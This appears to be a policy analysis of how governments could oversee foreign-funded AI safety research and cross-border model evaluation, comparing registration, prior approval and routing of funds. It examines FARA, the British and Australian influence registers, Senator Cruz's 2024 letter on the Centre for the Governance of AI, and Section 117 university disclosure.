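# Registration and oversight of foreign-funded AI safety research and cross-border model evaluation

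## Foreign money in AI safety research and the three ways states oversee it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems might cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Its researchers often receive funding from abroad. Governments have long overseen foreign money in charities, universities and health research, mainly in three ways. They can require recipients to register, to get consent before the money arrives, or to receive it through a bank account or body that the state chooses. There is a fair amount of evidence on what governments learn from these rules and what burdens the rules impose, though nearly all of it comes from outside AI. It is less clear whether similar rules would suit cross-border testing of AI models, where they might give governments useful knowledge or mainly delay the tests.

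The best-known branch of AI safety research is alignment, which *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes as work on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Other researchers study misuse, such as cyber-attacks and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, or the damage that a failing AI system could do in a hospital or a power grid. AISI's *Grants* page offers money for both. Others write about law and policy. The type of work matters legally because a law on foreign agents may count a policy paper, but not a theorem, as political activity.

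### Who pays and who receives

Outside the AI companies' own laboratories, private foundations appear to pay for most of this research. The largest is Coefficient Giving, an American funder that used to go by the name Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole previous year. (The "over $1 billion" for 2025 in Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*, covers every cause the organisation supports.)

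The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose numbers are often its compiler's best guesses, lists the other large donors. It reports that Longview Philanthropy directed $60 million in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026, while the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic goes from $30 million to $100 million. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the funding in 2025.

How much of this money crosses a border is unknown. Neither Coefficient Giving's update nor the bulletin splits its totals by country, so any estimate has to come from individual programmes and grants.

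The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one such programme, the Alignment Project, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. A UK government press release of February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, reports 60 funded projects in 8 countries and more than £27 million in total. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT, physicists and neuroscientists at Stanford, and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AISI planned a second round for the summer, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

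Companies also fund this research through the same channels. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, whose other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and Canadian and Australian public bodies. The separate AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with money from AI developers and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million and names the University of Toronto among its recipients.

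Two much smaller grants from an American funder, worth £23,575 together, paid for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's access to a shared office. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative* entry reproduces the funder's notice. A rule on foreign money has to deal with payments of this size as well as grants of $100 million or more.

### Testing models, and the two government testers

Model evaluation means testing an AI model for capabilities, dangerous behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. A third-party evaluator is a tester that is neither the model's developer nor its customer, such as a government institute, nonprofit or contractor. AISI fills this role in Britain under voluntary agreements with developers and has more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center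 for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reported. (Canada's AI Safety Institute uses the same acronym.) Since autumn 2026 the American centre has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a presidential order for agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", which probably led to the latest name change.

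Both bodies seek access to models before their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A few months earlier, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. It also says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to heed the centre, and that the centre played only a peripheral part in the 2026 decision to impose export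 controls on two Anthropic models.

### One grant under three rules

Suppose an American foundation wants to give a nonprofit laboratory abroad $300,000, or $25,000 a month, for three researchers to spend a year testing whether the safeguards on language models withstand attack. Such a grant would be ordinary. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, put typical grants at $200,000 to $2 million a year and accepted applicants from anywhere. It also warned that charities outside the United States might face extra due diligence, so the funder makes its own checks before any state does.

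**Registration** is a duty to enter oneself or an activity in an official register, without needing consent for each act. The laboratory files a form with its name, the foundation's name, the amount and perhaps the purpose. Some laws require the form before the money arrives and others after, and some require one entry per organisation and others one per gift. In the pure form of the rule, the foundation can send the $300,000 and the researchers can start work without any official's approval. The government keeps a record, whose accuracy depends on what the laboratory reported.

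Under **prior approval**, the laboratory must obtain official consent before it receives the money or starts the project. It sends a ministry much the same information. If the answer takes four months, the laboratory must postpone the work or draw $100,000 from reserves, which a three-person nonprofit probably lacks. The ministry can refuse, attach conditions or fail to reply, and for the laboratory no reply amounts to a refusal. Some versions of the rule apply to the money, while others apply to the project and have an official judge the experiment itself.

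**Routing** is a duty to receive foreign money through a body or bank account that the state designates. The laboratory opens the required account and the foundation pays into it. The government then learns of the payment from the bank, rather than relying on the laboratory to report it honestly, and can stop the money there. But routing covers only money. The foundation could pay a cloud company for $300,000 of computing time and let the laboratory use it, and the bank would have no record of the contribution. This gap is realistic in AI research, since the Alignment Project offers its grantees cloud computing credits. A law can close it by counting goods and services as foreign contributions, but the state must then rely on the recipient to declare them.

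States can combine the three, as India does in a system that includes a designated account at one New Delhi branch of the State Bank of India. Each instrument also has to cover regranting, in which a grantee passes part of a grant to another organisation. If the laboratory passes $50,000 to a university group in the same city, a register of direct foreign gifts will not show the group, and a consent that names only the laboratory may not cover it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions a small regranting budget within Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

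### Source, direction, content and use

A government may worry about foreign-funded research because of where the money comes from, who directs the work, what the work is, or what someone will use it for. Laws in this area tend to treat these as a single concern, although one can easily arise without the others.

An organisation can fund research without directing it. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes a statement issued with OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project that the money does not influence how the programme selects projects. If that is right, OpenAI is a source of the money but directs none of the research. Conversely, a laboratory could take instructions from a foreign ministry and receive nothing for it, and a law on foreign money would not cover that arrangement.

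American officials have inferred foreign direction from foreign funding. In February 2026, nineteen Republican state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to investigate more than 150 nonprofits under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the US law on work done for foreign principals. Fox News' *Republican attorneys general demand DOJ investigate foreign funding* reported that five foreign climate foundations had given the groups nearly $2 billion over a decade. The attorneys general argued that the foundations count as foreign principals because of where they are incorporated. That may be correct, but the Act applies to those who act as a principal's agent, and a bank transfer alone does not show that anyone gave orders. The letter did allege that the foundations used their money to direct activism, but proving this would require instructions, contracts or correspondence, which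 a register of gifts does not contain.

The source of the funding does not show what the work contains. The invented laboratory might produce a general theory of why safeguards fail, or a list of forty prompts that defeat a particular model, and either would go on the form as "AI safety research". The list is the sensitive one, and would be just as sensitive if a domestic charity had paid for it. A developer can use the list to repair its model and a criminal can use it to exploit the model, but neither has happened when the laboratory files its form. Approval of individual projects lets an official look at content, while routing shows little beyond the source and amount of the money. None of the three instruments shows how the results are used.

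Even "foreign" is hard to define. Resolution said at its launch that it has a large office in Berkeley, researchers working from London and Melbourne, and several founders who came from AISI. If an American nonprofit pays a researcher in London a salary, British research has received American money, but there may be no British organisation to register and no grant to approve.

### How to tell whether a regime works

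Four tests apply to every regime of this kind: coverage, how officials use the information, cost and delay, and the chilling effect.

Coverage is the share of the activity a regime is meant to reveal that appears in its records. A long register does not prove that a regime works, because coverage also depends on the total amount of activity. A register with 900 entries has 90 percent coverage if 1,000 organisations took foreign money, but 10 percent if 9,000 did. Registers also grow for reasons unrelated to finding hidden money, such as a wider legal definition or cautious lawyers who tell their clients to file when in doubt. The organisations that file most readily are usually those with nothing to conceal.

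Total spending on AI safety is poorly known, even where funders publish a lot. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending at $400 million, while the funder says $351 million, most likely because the two counts include different programmes. The bulletin's compiler also acknowledges not knowing the total of the funder's unpublished grants, which a register would need to add. The route of a payment can make the records more misleading. An American register that recorded only the immediate payer could list Yale's grant from the Alignment Project as British government money, though OpenAI and other American companies supplied part of the fund. A Canadian register could instead understate foreign involvement. Two projects at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, won support under the same British-led scheme, but Amii (2026) says the money came from a Canadian programme, so they would not belong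 on a Canadian register of foreign gifts.

The second test is whether anyone uses the records. Good evidence would be an inquiry that began with a filing, or a covert funder whom officials found by comparing entries. The number of forms received does not show whether they are used.

Cost and delay cover fees, staff hours, legal advice and waiting time. Delay should be judged against the time funders normally take, which is short in AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution's $160 million grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. AISI's Challenge Fund, a government scheme, sets a timetable of up to about ten weeks from application to decision. A 90-day wait for official consent, if it came after the funder's decision, would roughly triple the time for Resolution's grant and more than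 double it for AISI's. Some recipients would then wait again for the money, because the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that the fund normally pays monthly, after the laboratory has spent the money.

The chilling effect is lawful activity that people give up because of a rule's cost, risk or stigma. It is the hardest of the four to measure, since a grant that nobody applied for leaves no record. Researchers must infer it from surveys, or from a fall in activity that nothing else explains. It also makes a shrinking register hard to interpret, because both covert and harmless funders may have left. Vague rules probably make the chilling effect worse. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, reports a Justice Department warning that anyone who furthers a foreign power's "goals" in public activity must notify the government.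 Klippenstein is hostile to the warning, but if he describes it accurately, an American who writes about AI policy on a foreign grant would struggle to know whether it applies.

### No regime written for AI safety

As of November 2026, no state is known to have a registration, approval or routing regime written specifically for foreign-funded AI safety research. This is based on publicly visible information, and a provision inside a general research-security law could easily escape notice.

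The closest developments are American and concern nonprofits or AI politics in general. Mondaq's *Government Scrutiny Of Nonprofits Intensifies* summarises a February 2026 House committee hearing on foreign influence in nonprofits. In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published a report alleging foreign influence on campaigns against American data centres. The institute also cited a Senate-hosted event on AI risk, where it said two of the four panellists had ties to the Chinese government. Its head of research, Sam Lyman, told Fox News in *Chinese propaganda, Singham network, foreign dark money linked to campaigns* that lawmakers need to see who funds the campaigns shaping AI policy. That is a reasonable argument for disclosure in lobbying, but a weaker one for overseeing a laboratory that studies safeguards, because its findings are hard to predict from its funding.

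So the evidence has to come from other fields, and some of it will apply better than the rest. Findings about delay should apply to AI safety fairly well, and may understate the harm, because funders here decide in weeks and the models under study are soon out of date. Findings about coverage apply less well, because one foundation supplies most of the known money and publishes many of its grants. A government could learn a good deal from that foundation's website, which is not true of foreign giving to charities in general. The comparison is weaker still for model evaluation, since a foreign tester needs access to the model from abroad but may need no foreign money.

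## Registers of work done on behalf of a foreign principal

American politicians who object to foreign involvement in AI policy have repeatedly turned to the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Congress passed it in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda, hoping that publicity would deter more of it, according to FARA.us, a website run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. The Act requires people who do certain work inside the United States on behalf of a foreign principal to publish details of the relationship. It probably doesn't cover most AI safety research, but it may cover policy work by the same organisations.

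### Who counts as an agent

An agent must register if it acts for a foreign principal and carries out a listed activity, unless an exemption applies.

According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the term "foreign principal" includes foreign governments and political parties, nearly anyone outside the United States, and any entity organised under foreign law or with its principal place of business abroad. A Swiss foundation is a foreign principal, and so is AISI, which is part of the British government. Coefficient Giving is American, so its grants to American laboratories involve no foreign principal.

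The agency test is harder. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, an agent is someone who acts as a foreign principal's representative or employee, or "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of one. The order or request can also come from an intermediary that a foreign principal controls or largely finances. Suppose a Danish foundation pays most of an American charity's budget, and the charity tells a consultant to lobby Congress in the foundation's interest. The consultant may be an agent, because the charity is foreign-financed. The charity is an agent only if it, in turn, takes orders or requests from someone. "Request" is the loosest word in the test. In a 1982 case about an American group that raised money for Irish republicans, a federal appeals court placed it between a command and a plea.

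The listed activities are political activities, public relations and political consulting, handling money for the principal, and representing its interests before American officials. Political activities include anything the agent does with the intent to influence officials, or any section of the public, on American policy. Commenting on a draft federal standard for AI models would clearly count, but publishing a paper on how a neural network stores facts probably would not.

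Under the money category, an American body that regrants a foreign foundation's money at the foundation's direction might be an agent even if it does no political work. *FARA And Nonprofits*, an article by Caplin & Drysdale's lawyers on Mondaq, says the Justice Department had applied this category only to political or governmental fundraising until 2024, when it raised the possibility of a wider reading.

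### What a registrant files

An agent must register within ten days of agreeing to act, and may not start work before registering. The agent files forms that identify the foreign principal and describe the agreement, and attaches the organisation's founding documents. Each employee who works on the principal's behalf, other than clerical staff, also files a short form. After registering, the agent reports every six months. Each filing costs $305 per foreign principal, so the first registration and the first two reports cost $915.

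Record-keeping is probably a bigger burden than the fees. A registrant must keep its correspondence with the principal, contracts, bank records and, if it is an organisation, minute books for three years after the registration ends. Justice Department and FBI officials may inspect these records. The registrant must also put a conspicuous label on material it distributes for the principal, so a think tank could have to publish a policy paper that identifies its author as a foreign agent.

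The Department of Justice does not review drafts or give prior approval, and accepting a form does not mean that it endorses the contents. Someone who is unsure whether to register can pay $96 for an advisory opinion, which the Department tries to issue within 30 days of receiving all the information it needs. That wait is reasonable for a lobbying firm, but it is more than twice the 12 days Coefficient Giving took to approve one recent grant.

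A willful violation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (Danilewitz, Chakravarty et al., 2026), an annual review by the law firm Saul Ewing, explains that "willful" means the person knew that the law prohibited the conduct. An honest mistake is therefore not a crime, though the Department can still ask a court to order registration.

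### The exemptions that research organisations rely on

FARA exempts "bona fide" religious, scholastic, academic, scientific and artistic pursuits. The Justice Department holds that the agent's activities must be limited to those pursuits, and that political activity in the foreign principal's interests removes the exemption. A university physics group can easily stay within this limit, but it is harder for an AI safety organisation that publishes experiments and also briefs legislators on what to do about the results.

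Nonprofits have therefore leaned on a second exemption, for activities that do not serve "predominantly a foreign interest". For years the test was fairly clear. A nonprofit qualified if no foreign government or party directed the work and the work was not meant to promote their interests. In 2023 and 2024 the Department began to weigh foreign interests in general, including private ones. In January 2025 it proposed a "totality of the circumstances" test and four situations in which the exemption would not apply. According to Danilewitz and colleagues, one of these is work that a foreign government finances or supervises, directly or indirectly. If the Department adopts that exclusion, an American academic who has an AISI grant and does policy work at AISI's request could not use this exemption.

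The Justice Department's revision of the FARA regulations is still pending. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) quotes the Department's August statement that it is considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals and wider exemptions for corporations and law firms. The quoted passage does not mention nonprofits. In late November, lawyers such as Bowman and Ginsburg (2026), in *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime*, were still describing the changes as only likely.

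Other exemptions cover private commercial activity, legal representation and lobbyists who have registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The lobbying exemption does not apply when a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary. Whoever claims an exemption has to prove that it applies.

### The British and Australian schemes

Britain and Australia have newer registers that define foreign principals more narrowly. The UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, created by the National Security Act 2023, began in July 2025. Its ordinary tier applies to anyone whom a "foreign power" directs to carry out political influence activities in Britain, such as lobbying ministers. Foreign powers are essentially states, their agencies and their governing parties, so a private foundation does not count. The person must register within 28 days of making the arrangement and faces up to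 two years in prison for failing to do so.

The enhanced tier is much broader, covering almost any activity in Britain that a specified foreign power directs, whether or not it is political. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The government placed Russia and Iran in this tier at the start. A London laboratory that tested a model's safeguards on the instructions of a Russian state agency would have to register before starting the tests, even if it had no contact with politicians. FARA has no equivalent for purely scientific work.

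Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme Act 2018 is closer to FARA because acting on a foreign principal's "order or request" is enough to trigger it. But the principal must be a foreign government, a political organisation, or a company or person with close government ties, and the activity must aim at political or governmental influence. Deliberate failure to register can bring up to five years in prison. Neither country has a general exemption for academic research, though researchers have less need for an exemption where private foreign funders do not count as foreign principals.

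These definitions leave a large gap in the coverage of AI safety funding. When an American foundation funds a British or Australian laboratory, FARA does not apply because the work takes place abroad with American money, and the other two registers do not apply because the funder is private. Much of the known cross-border money in the field comes from American foundations, so a government could read all three registers and learn very little about that money.

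### Three cases

An American laboratory that receives an unrestricted grant from a Swiss foundation for interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, would not have to register under FARA. The foundation is a foreign principal, but the laboratory is not its agent, because the foundation has not ordered or requested any particular work. The laboratory is also not engaged in politics, so it carries out no listed activity. Even if the foundation chose the experiments, the academic exemption should cover them. A grant of $30 million would be treated the same as one of $30,000, since FARA has no test based on amount. The British and Australian schemes would not apply either, simply because the foundation is private.

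The case is different if the foundation commissions a brief urging Congress to require safety testing, then edits the draft. The commission looks like a request, and the editing looks like direction. Because the brief is a political activity, the academic exemption no longer applies, and the duty to register depends on whether the work serves "predominantly a foreign interest". If the foundation is private and has no government behind it, the author would probably be exempt under the older reading but could not be confident of that under the newer one. If AISI had commissioned the same brief, the author would almost certainly need to register. In Britain, an equivalent brief commissioned by an American foundation to influence Parliament would not be registrable.

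The third case is a US branch run by a foreign parent. Agency is easy to show because a parent normally directs its branch. If the branch only runs experiments, the academic exemption should apply. Once its staff comment on federal standards or meet legislators on the parent's behalf, they are in roughly the same position as the person who wrote the commissioned brief. This case has also come closest to a real test in AI safety.

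### Senator Cruz's letter on the Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI policy. Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), which published the letter. The letter was prompted by an invitation-only conference in San Francisco on safety frameworks for advanced models, which the Centre was hosting with AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute.

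Cruz alleged that the Centre had engaged in political activity in the United States without registering. He pointed to its comments on federal requests for information about AI policy, its appearance at a Senate forum on AI, and meetings in which its staff lobbied policymakers in Washington. He also said that the Centre seemed to have helped shape a draft federal document on the misuse of AI models, which cites it several times, and that it belonged to a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute. Most of this is ordinary work for a policy institute, and much of it was public.

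Cruz based his legal theory on the Centre's structure. The Centre is organised and mainly located in Britain, and he described its American branch as a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office in New York. Most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens, and its director lived in Britain. Cruz also argued that the academic exemption could not apply, because the Department had advised in 2023 that any political activity would invalidate it.

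More broadly, Cruz accused European governments of trying to export restrictive AI rules and censorship to the United States, and criticised the Biden administration for working with Britain on model evaluation without clear instructions from Congress. He wanted an investigation partly for these reasons, but they are not among FARA's criteria for registration.

Cruz called the Centre a "principal of a foreign agent" and concluded that it should register, although the duty to register falls on agents. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), took him to mean that the American branch acts for foreign controllers, which is a more plausible argument. Under the statute, even an individual employee of a foreign organisation can be an agent, so staff who lobbied in Washington might have had to register whether or not the branch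 was itself an agent.

The letter also overstates the importance of foreign funding. Cruz quoted the statute's phrase about activities financed by a foreign principal as though it described the organisation that must register. In the full sentence, the phrase describes the intermediary who gives an agent its orders. On his reading, an American nonprofit funded mostly from abroad could become an agent without taking instructions from anyone, as long as its political work served the funder's interests. The statute requires an instruction or request, or at least a relationship such as employment.

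Cruz also wrote that no exemption applied, but he discussed only the academic one. Nonprofits usually relied on the exemption for work that does not predominantly serve a foreign interest. To rule that out under the older reading, he would have needed to show that the British government directed the Centre's lobbying, or that the Centre meant to promote that government's interests. He mentioned research collaborations with AISI and the joint conference. Those are reasons to ask whether either was true, but two organisations can collaborate without one directing the other.

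Cruz asked Garland for any record of the Centre's registration, for the Department's correspondence with it, and for related communications about the Department's own AI initiative. He set a deadline of 12 December 2024, 39 days before the administration changed. A registration would appear in the public database, but the Department keeps its investigations confidential, so an inquiry that did not lead to registration would leave little public trace. According to Mondaq's article on nonprofits, similar letters and hearings have appeared regularly since 2016, with little visible effect on enforcement.

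### The 2026 requests

Two requests from Congress in 2026 also linked FARA to AI, but they concerned campaigns against data centres and AI infrastructure rather than safety research. In June, Nomani (2026) reported in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid to 'kneecap' American* that Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas had asked Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche to investigate Chinese attempts to turn Americans against data centres. Cotton touched on AI safety once in his letter, noting that Xue Lan, a speaker at Senator Bernie Sanders's event on AI risk, was affiliated with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

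On 21 July Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five colleagues wrote to Blanche (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They asked whether groups that lobby or campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA, and whether nonprofits were hiding foreign influence. Their evidence came largely from Fox News and two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes an understanding of Bitcoin in public policy. They also cited an OpenAI report on influence operations linked to China. OpenAI is a useful source because it can observe misuse of its own products, but it needs data centres and so has a stake in the debate.

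In the press release for its first report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) alleged three kinds of foreign influence. It said that Chinese and Russian state media had criticised American data centres, and that nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, had campaigned against the centres for nearly five years and worked openly with Chinese state media. It also said that the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's philanthropic organisations and the British billionaire Alan Parker's Oak Foundation had given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. Some of these groups signed a letter calling for a national moratorium on data centres, and a bill followed 107 days later.

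These allegations differ greatly in strength under FARA. Collaboration with state media could produce evidence of requests or direction, and an investigator would have a reason to look for it. A signature by a grantee shows only that a foundation funded a group that took a position. Many of the more than 230 signatories may have received no foreign money, and the 107 days do not show that anyone caused the bill. The institute itself recommended a new law requiring advocacy groups to disclose foreign funding, which makes most sense if FARA does not already require this.

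State officials had made a similar argument about climate policy. In December 2025, 26 Republican attorneys general asked the Department to investigate two climate groups. The request about five foreign climate foundations followed two months later. Fox News reported that the foundations included Oak and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, and that the figures in this second letter came from Americans for Public Trust, a conservative watchdog. The attorneys general correctly stressed that nonprofits bear the burden of proving an exemption, but that burden matters only once the government has shown that the nonprofit is an agent. An AI safety group could easily face the same argument, since it may have a foreign funder and favour rules that slow American companies.

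### What the register catches

The best-known official assessment of FARA is a 2016 audit by the Justice Department's Inspector General. As Danilewitz and colleagues summarise it, registrations had fallen over several decades and the Department rarely enforced the Act. The auditors blamed registration fees, broad exemptions, the government's weak civil powers to demand information, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which gave some agents a lawful alternative to registering under FARA. Officials in different parts of the Department disagreed about what FARA enforcement was for, and the Department had no overall strategy. The audit made 14 recommendations.

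This is good evidence of poor administration, but it does not show what share of the agents who should have registered did so, because nobody knows how many there were. Some of the decline came from people who had moved to the lobbying register and were complying with the law.

After 2016 the Department published its advisory opinions and brought several prominent prosecutions. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" and closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The Department told its FARA Unit to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. Filings still rose slightly in 2025, which suggests that fear of prosecution was not the main reason people registered. One year is too short to settle the point, and professional lobbyists may register out of habit or because clients expect it. The people who kept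 filing are probably those whose work was already fairly open. Danilewitz and colleagues list Japan, Canada, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia among the most common countries of new principals, but not China or Russia.

A target that resists can also go years without registering. Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA Enforcement Update* (Mondaq, 2025) reports that the Department sent a letter to AJ+, an American affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, telling it to register within 30 days. More than five years later, AJ+ had not registered and the Department had not sued. This appears to be the only such case, so most recipients of these letters either comply or end up in court.

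A 2024 appeals court ruling, *Attorney General v. Wynn*, created a larger gap. The court held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the principal, so the government cannot use a civil suit to force registration afterwards. This matters little for a lobbyist with a ten-year contract, but a policy brief takes perhaps two months and could be finished before the Department sent its first letter. A bill in Congress would close the gap by making the duty continue after the work ends.

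The Act has produced some convictions. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted former congressman David Rivera and his associate Esther Nuhfer of secretly lobbying for Venezuela's government in connection with a $50 million contract. *FARA's Future*, written by WilmerHale's lawyers and published on Mondaq, also describes the mayor of Arcadia, California, who pleaded guilty to working for Chinese officials on a website that posed as local news. That charge came under Section 951, a related law on agents of foreign governments. In both cases the offence was a failure to register or notify, so prosecutors used the law for its penalties, and the filings of people who did register played no obvious part.

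Australia's parliamentary committee on intelligence and security concluded in March 2024 that the country's scheme had significant flaws and had failed to achieve its purpose, and called for substantial reform. The British scheme is too new for a comparable assessment.

These results apply reasonably well to AI policy organisations, which do the same kind of work as other think tanks. They are of little use for understanding technical laboratories, which these registers were never meant to cover. A longer list of registered lobbyists would not help an official who wanted to know which foreign funders support research on dangerous capabilities.

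### Publicity and its costs

The case for a register is strongest when the audience cannot judge a message without knowing who is behind it. Suppose a federal agency receives a technical comment that recommends weaker security for AI models. If a foreign intelligence service asked for the comment, the agency would want to know, even if every sentence in it were true. A register can supply that information without banning the comment or delaying it much, and registering costs the author $305. Readers of the Arcadia website would have been better off with such a label, and those who wanted Beijing's view could still have read it. By this reasoning, even incomplete coverage is useful, because the penalty makes covert work riskier and prosecutors gain a charge that is easier to prove than espionage.

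This argument works well for governments that hide behind intermediaries. It is weaker for a foundation that publishes its grants, since the audience can already find out who paid. It also needs a rule that honest people can apply to themselves. FARA does not always give them one, because it relies on words such as "request" and "predominantly" and on a multi-factor test whose status is uncertain. Advisory opinions used to help, but in late 2025 the Department published 17 new ones and then took them down, so the latest on its website date from September 2024.

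Arkansas, Texas, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Louisiana introduced their own state registers in 2025. Foley & Lardner's *A New Year and a Renewed Focus on Foreign Influence Laws* notes that the state laws lack some or all of FARA's commercial, legal and lobbying exemptions, and that their definitions differ. They mostly target adversaries such as China and Russia, so a British or Swiss grant should not trigger them. Joint safety research with a Chinese institute might need closer review if it included policy advice. The proposed federal FRONT Act would also tie registration to funding from such countries.

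A vague law also leaves officials free to choose their targets. In 1951 the Justice Department prosecuted the writer W.E.B. Du Bois and his colleagues under FARA over the Peace Information Center, which had campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, and a judge acquitted them. Recent events also suggest politically selective prosecution, though the evidence is incomplete. In a memorandum issued seven months after Bondi restricted FARA prosecutions, President Trump told counterterrorism investigators to look at nongovernmental organisations with foreign ties that break FARA while supporting domestic terrorism. Prosecutors cited Bondi's policy when they dropped foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar, whom Trump later pardoned on the remaining charges. But no FARA prosecution had followed from the memorandum by May 2026, according to Danilewitz and colleagues, and the Rivera conviction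 shows that the Department has continued with at least some older cases against politicians of the president's own party. The political pattern is clearer in the requests for investigation, which Republican officials have aimed at climate groups, opponents of data centres and an AI safety institute.

In September 2026 the Department reminded the public of the penalties for failing to register. Prosecutors have five years from an agent's last act to bring a criminal case. Because that is longer than a presidential term, an American policy institute that accepts a foreign commission today has to consider how both this administration and the next will interpret the Act.

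## Disclosure, labels and limits triggered by foreign money

Registration as a foreign agent depends on who directs the work, which is hard for officials to establish. Other laws avoid this problem by applying whenever the money is foreign, even if the funder gives no instructions. The mildest only require the recipient to report the money. Harsher ones cap the amount a recipient may take or make it describe itself publicly as foreign-funded.

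### What American universities must report

The main American law of this kind is Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, which dates from 1986. It covers accredited colleges and universities that receive federal financial assistance, according to *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act*, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service. A university must file a report when its gifts and contracts from one foreign source reach $250,000 in a calendar year. Two gifts of $130,000 in one year would be reportable if they came from the same Swiss foundation, but not if they came from two different foundations. The university files by 31 January or 31 July, whichever comes first, and does not need anyone's consent to spend the money.

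The statute requires universities to report only the total amount and the country for money from a private source. They report money from foreign governments separately, and they must give more detail about gifts and contracts that carry conditions. If a university fails to report, the Justice Department can sue it and recover the cost of enforcement. The U.S. Department of Education also warns that the university could lose access to federal student aid, which is a much bigger threat to most universities than a lawsuit.

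Only a narrow part of AI safety funding would be disclosed under Section 117, mainly large foreign grants to university groups. Grants from the British government's Alignment Project averaged roughly £450,000, so a typical one to Yale or MIT would be well above the threshold. But an independent nonprofit laboratory does not have to report under Section 117, however much it receives, and a university does not have to report a grant from Coefficient Giving, because that money is American.

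### What enforcement uncovered

The government hardly enforced Section 117 for most of the law's history. Higher Education Today's *Department of Education’s Final Section 117 Information Collection Request* (2020) notes that the law did not appear to be a priority until 2019. The change came after Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a Senate committee in 2018 that China was exploiting the openness of American research. The Education Department then opened investigations into Harvard, MIT, Cornell and other universities.

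In an October 2020 report, the U.S. Department of Education said that 12 investigations had led institutions to disclose $6.5 billion in previously unreported foreign money. A new online portal had also recorded about 7,000 transactions worth $3.8 billion, and about 60 of the institutions that used it had never filed before. NAICU (2020), an association of private universities, described the $3.8 billion as previously unreported too. The department's wording is more cautious, and some of that money may have been new.

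This is some of the best evidence that a disclosure law can miss a great deal of money when nobody checks compliance. It doesn't show what share of foreign money universities report, because the department did not choose the 12 universities at random and nobody knows what a full search of the others would have found. It is also weak evidence of hidden influence, since a university may fail to report a harmless contract because its fundraising and research offices keep separate records.

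Reporting has risen sharply since then. Universities have reported $67.6 billion since 1986, most of it after 2019. For 2025, they reported over 8,300 transactions worth more than $5.2 billion. Between late February and mid-December of that year, they reported more than $2 billion after the deadline. That figure cannot be compared directly with the $5.2 billion, because a late report may concern a gift from years earlier.

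In the 2025 figures, foreign money also corresponds only loosely to the threats that officials worry about. Qatar was the largest source, at over $1.1 billion, followed by the United Kingdom, at $633 million. China accounted for $528 million, about a tenth of the total. Carnegie Mellon, which has a campus in Qatar, was the largest recipient.

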